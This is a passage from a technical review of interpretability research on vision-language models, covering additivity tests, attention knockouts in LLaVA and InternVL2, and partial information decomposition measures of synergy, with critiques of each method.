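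|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: intent of the post | AUC | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: semiotic relation of image and caption | AUC | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
| Instagram: contextual relation of image and caption | AUC | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: relation of image and text | F1 | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: which post is more popular | accuracy | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter: sentiment, small set | AUC | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
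| Twitter: sentiment, larger set | accuracy | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

Only one task lost a noticeable amount, 2.4 points. On the larger sentiment set, the interactive model beat the linear one by almost 5 points, and almost all of that advantage remained after the projection. The advantage therefore came from better treatment of each input separately, though a researcher might well have credited it to interactions between image and text. Except on the task with the 2.4-point loss, the original model and its projection chose the same label in over 95% of cases, about as often as two copies of a model trained from different random starting points.

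Unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that a model's scores are additive. A model might score 1 if both the text and the image have some property, and 0 otherwise. The projection turns its scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 into 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. This removes the interaction, but a cut-off at 0.5 still gives the same four decisions. Hessel and Lee found that when each input is a single yes-or-no feature, a sum is good enough for 14 of the 16 possible functions, all except "the inputs match" and "the inputs differ". But when they sampled over 5 million random logical functions with three features per input, a sum could fit none of them perfectly. So their seven results are about particular models on particular data, and don't show that posts with images can be understood additively.

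EMAP takes a lot of compute for a large model, since 500 examples require 250,000 runs. It also averages over pairs that make little sense, such as a question about a dog paired with a photograph of an empty kitchen.

### Combination without exchange, and exchange without combination

Many image search systems encode the text and the image in separate runs, so the exchange effect is zero, and score the pair by a dot product. Let $t$ and $v$ now stand for the two vectors, with averages $\bar t$ and $\bar v$ over the collection. The average score of $t$ over all images is $t\cdot\bar v$, the average score of $v$ over all texts is $\bar t\cdot v$, and the overall average is $\bar t\cdot\bar v$. The projection therefore removes

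$$t\cdot v-t\cdot\bar v-\bar t\cdot v+\bar t\cdot\bar v=(t-\bar t)\cdot(v-\bar v).$$

This is the similarity of the two vectors after subtracting the averages. If the encoders give +1 to chairs and −1 to bicycles, in both text and images, both averages are zero and the scores are 1, −1, −1 and 1. The projection replaces all four scores with 0. The original scores are therefore as far from additive as they can be, although neither stream received anything from the other and only a single multiplication at the end combined them.

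The converse is a model that copies image information into the text's tokens and then only adds it. Suppose attention changes the text's activations from $a(t)$ to $a(t)+b(v)$, and the output step multiplies them by a fixed vector $w$. The score is

$$w\cdot\bigl(a(t)+b(v)\bigr)=w\cdot a(t)+w\cdot b(v).$$

A partner swap would show a large exchange effect, a probe could recover details of the image from the text's tokens, and blocking the attention would change the output. EMAP would still leave every score unchanged. Something close to this probably happened on the smaller Twitter sentiment set. The best interactive model there was a version of LXMERT, which has layers that connect image and text, and its score didn't fall when Hessel and Lee removed the interactions. But they did not measure how much information those layers moved.

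| | Additive result | Non-additive result |
|---|---|---|
| **No exchange** | Two separate classifiers whose scores are added | Two separate encoders and a dot product |
| **Exchange** | Image information copied into the text's tokens and added | A question whose tokens select what to use from the image |

### From image to question to answer

Attention knockouts can establish exchange, and two studies from November 2024 used them to trace the path of image information through a vision-language model. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, examined the LLaVA series, in which the question follows the image. They took six types of question from GQA and kept only examples that the model answered correctly. Then they blocked one set of links at a time, in nine neighbouring layers, and measured the relative fall in the probability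 of the right answer. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

| Blocked path | Layers with the largest effect | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | about 0–4 | about 60% on average |
| Image to question | near 10 | about 21% in four tasks, less in the other two |
| Question to last position | middle layers | up to about 30% on questions about attributes |
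| Image to last position | none in most tasks | negligible |

The last position, which produces the answer, apparently gets most of what it needs about the image from the question's tokens, which have picked it up earlier. Zhang and colleagues studied what these tokens pick up by separating the patches that show the objects in the question from the rest. The early effect on the question's tokens came mainly from the other patches, and the later effect came mainly from the objects. They conclude that the model first passes general information about the image to the question and then the relevant details.

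Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked the much larger InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 photographs. They used another language model to compare the objects in the normal description with those mentioned after a knockout, and scored the agreement with F1. Even harmless knockouts scored only about 0.8, because the second model's judgments were not fully consistent. When the description's tokens could not attend to the image in any layer, the score was 0.4. All the image information in those descriptions had to come through the few tokens of the request. The model still mentioned the main objects, such as a pigeon or a cat in a sink, but left out others, such as a bagel and toothpaste.

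When Kaduri and colleagues instead stopped the request's tokens from attending to the image, the score was zero. The model repeated an apology or replied that it had no access to images, even though the description's tokens could still attend to every patch. They take this as confirmation that the request's tokens hold a compressed version of the image. The score of 0.4 is better evidence for that, because the zero could have other causes. The model may have lacked only the information that there was an image, or the knockout may have produced activations unlike any in training.

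The two studies disagree about the direct path from image to output, probably because of the task. A question such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" specifies what information is needed, so the model can gather it in the question's tokens before answering. The prompt "Describe the image" doesn't single out any detail, and a long description needs many details, which may not fit in a few tokens. The direct path can matter for short answers too, as in the object-naming experiments of Salazar and colleagues.

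The studies also disagree about the early layers. In InternVL2, leaving the links from the image open only in layers 20–40, a quarter of the network, brought the score back to 0.75–0.81. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports a similar pattern for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Blocking attention between image and text in layers 1–7 lowered accuracy on GQA only from 62.0% to 61.5%, while blocking it in layers 9–15 lowered it to 51.7%. The large early effect that Zhang and colleagues found may come partly from their measure, because an answer whose probability falls by 60%, from 0.9 to 0.36, can still be the most probable option. The models also differ, and Zhang and colleagues found less early transfer from the background patches in the 7B model than in the 13B one. In any case, when the early layers are blocked, the question's tokens can still get information from the image's tokens from layer 8 onward.

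Researchers still use this method. *From Vision to Language* (2026) blocks separate parts of the prompt from attending to a video. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) traces information through a longer sequence in an audio-visual model, containing several candidate inputs, a question and a reference input. In the middle layers, the candidates and the question pass information to the reference, and in late layers only the reference affects the last position. The question's role in LLaVA thus seems to come more from its late position in the sequence, where it can draw on everything before it, than from its being a question.

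None of these knockouts tests for combination, because a model that only adds image information to the text would also do worse without it. The description task can't reveal an interaction either, since its text is the same for every photograph and a test for interaction has to vary both inputs. A suitable test could pair a photograph of a door to the left of a bed, and its mirror image, with two questions, "Is the door to the left or the right of the bed?" and "Is the bed to the left or the right of the door?" The correct answers form the same pattern as the matching captions, so no additive score for "left" over "right" can get all four right. A model that answers all four correctly has combined the inputs non-additively. Repeating the test with the links from image to question blocked would show whether the combination depends on those links.

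### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition (PID) approaches combination through statistics. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, on average. With a visual source $X_V$, a language source $X_L$ and a target $Y$, such as the answer, PID divides what the two sources provide together into four parts:

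$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S.$$

Redundant information $R$ is available from either source, unique information $U_V$ or $U_L$ from only one of them, and synergistic information $S$ only from both together. If the target is whether a caption matches a photograph, and chairs and bicycles are equally common in both, neither source alone provides any information about the target. Both together determine it, so they provide 1 bit of information, all of it synergistic.

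Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, applied PID to every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B, using the same six types of question as Zhang and colleagues. They averaged the image tokens' activations to get $X_V$ and the question tokens' activations to get $X_L$. They then reduced the number of dimensions and transformed the results so that they could use formulas for Gaussian variables.

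The pattern across layers was much the same in all six tasks and both models. Vision-unique information was highest in the first two layers and then declined. Language-unique information dipped around layer 13 and rose steeply from about layer 19. At the end, language-unique information made up about four fifths of the total and vision-unique information about 6%. The abstract gives the final share of synergy as below 2%, but the paper's table shows an average of 5.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and no task below 2%. Wu and colleagues conclude that these models translate visual evidence into the language stream and reason there, rather than fusing the two at the end.

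A model could have a large language-unique share and still use the image, because by the late layers the question's tokens have already drawn on the image, and the information they took from it counts as part of the language source. Similarly, suppose the caption's tokens attend to the photograph and compute whether the two match. $X_L$ then contains the answer by itself, so the bit that was synergistic in terms of the original inputs is now language-unique, and synergy is zero. Synergy can therefore be low in a late layer even if earlier layers combined the inputs in a highly non-additive way.

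To test their account, Wu and colleagues blocked attention from the question to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that three quantities would rise in the final layer: vision-unique information, because it would stay in the image's tokens; synergy, because the model would have to process the two sources jointly in a less efficient way; and the total, because compensating would take extra processing. The table gives the changes in percent.

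| Type of question | Vision-unique | Synergy | Total | Predictions met | Language-unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a spatial relation | +18.1 | +25.9 | +8.6 | 3 | +7.7 |
| Logic about objects | +7.7 | +9.8 | +4.1 | 3 | +3.8 |
| Where an object is | 0 | +25.2 | +10.0 | 2 | +9.5 |
| Choose an attribute | +6.0 | −5.0 | −2.1 | 1 | −3.3 |
| Choose a category | +4.5 | −3.9 | −0.9 | 1 | −2.7 |
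| Compare attributes | −86.3 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.4 |

The 86.3% fall is from 0.08 bits to 0.01, so it means little. All three predictions held in only two of the six tasks. Wu and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the type of task. For instance, they say that redundant information makes some tasks robust. They had expected weaker effects in such tasks, but not opposite effects.

The last column is a bigger problem for their account. With the links blocked in every layer, nothing from the image can reach the question's tokens. If late language-unique information were mostly translated visual evidence, it should have dropped sharply, but it fell by at most 3.3% and rose in half the tasks. Most of what this quantity measures apparently has little to do with the image.

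The numbers also can't be literal amounts of information. A yes-or-no answer contains at most 1 bit, and 10 bits are enough to tell 1,000 examples apart, but the table for LLaVA-1.5 gives 13.6 bits for the logic questions, which have yes-or-no answers, and 32 bits for choosing a category. Wu and colleagues call their values proxies and advise caution with the absolute figures. The values don't quite match the stated method either, which sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(X_V;Y)$ and $I(X_L;Y)$. This always makes one of the unique terms zero, but both are above zero in most of the reported tasks. The study is an interesting attempt to identify what kind of information moves, but it is weak evidence about how LLaVA combines image and text.

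### Synergy depends on the definition

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain why PID needs a choice that the data cannot make. The decomposition has to satisfy three equations, the one above and

$$I(X_V;Y)=R+U_V,\qquad I(X_L;Y)=R+U_L,$$

but it has four unknowns. A researcher has to define one of the four parts before the others follow. There are many proposals, some based on requirements that contradict each other, and Riedl and Rosas conclude that none is preferable in every case.

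Wu and colleagues use the minimum rule just described. A definition by Bertschinger and colleagues from 2014 works differently. It considers every joint distribution in which each source separately has the same relationship to the target as in the data, finds the one in which the two sources together are least informative, and counts the excess in the real data as synergy. The two small tables from the start show how much this can matter, if all four pairs are equally common and the score is the target:

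| | Cheerfulness (additive) | Matching (not additive) |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the text alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information from the image alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information from both | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Synergy, minimum rule | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Synergy, Bertschinger and colleagues | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Under the minimum rule, the text and the image of the cheerful post count as sharing 1 bit because each provides 1 bit, even though the bits are different. The remaining bit of the 2-bit total must then be synergy. The other definition assigns each source its own unique bit, which leaves no synergy. Depending on the definition, a sum can therefore have as much synergy as a perfect test for matching, or none, so a synergy estimate is not a reliable test for additivity.

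The equations also give $S=I(X_V,X_L;Y)-I(X_V;Y)-I(X_L;Y)+R$, so raising the estimate of redundancy raises the estimate of synergy by the same amount. Riedl and Rosas note that the minimum rule gives an upper limit on redundancy. For the same data, the rule must therefore give the highest synergy of any definition that satisfies the equations.

Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, used the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues on 26 models and found a lot of synergy on two of four benchmarks. In the models whose layers they could analyse, including LLaVA-1.5, synergy rose sharply in the final layer, where Wu and colleagues found little. The difference in definitions can't explain this disagreement by itself, because the minimum rule should have made the estimates of Wu and colleagues higher.

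A likelier reason is that the two studies chose different sources and targets, a choice that Riedl and Rosas also count among the researcher's decisions. Wu and colleagues examine what information the image's and question's activations at one layer carry about the answer. Xiu and colleagues keep the input embeddings as the sources and examine how the model's prediction at each layer depends on them. When the question's tokens have already combined image and text information, Xiu and colleagues count the result as synergy, while Wu and colleagues count it as language-unique information.

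The estimates of Xiu and colleagues have their own bias towards synergy. They used multiple-choice questions and measured what the image provides alone by replacing the text with noise. Without the question and the options, an image gives no reason to choose B over C, so almost anything useful in the image counts as synergy. Vision-unique information was indeed small throughout. Still, on the two benchmarks where synergy was high, models with higher synergy estimates lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image (rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74). This is good evidence that the measure tracks reliance on the image, but that reliance could be additive.

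Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, found broadly the same patterns in 20 vision-language models. Synergy exceeded text-unique information on three benchmarks, and the reverse was true on three others that depend more on knowledge or on relations between objects. For models that process video and sound, they changed the quantity to

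$$I(Y;V,A\mid T),$$

which is the information that the video $V$ and the audio $A$ provide about the answer when the model already has the question $T$. This avoids counting the mere need for a question as synergy. Even on questions about music videos that were meant to require both sight and sound, most of the information was then unique to one of them, more often the video. When Fang and colleagues gave the models the video or the audio of a different example, the results also pointed to a stronger reliance on the video.
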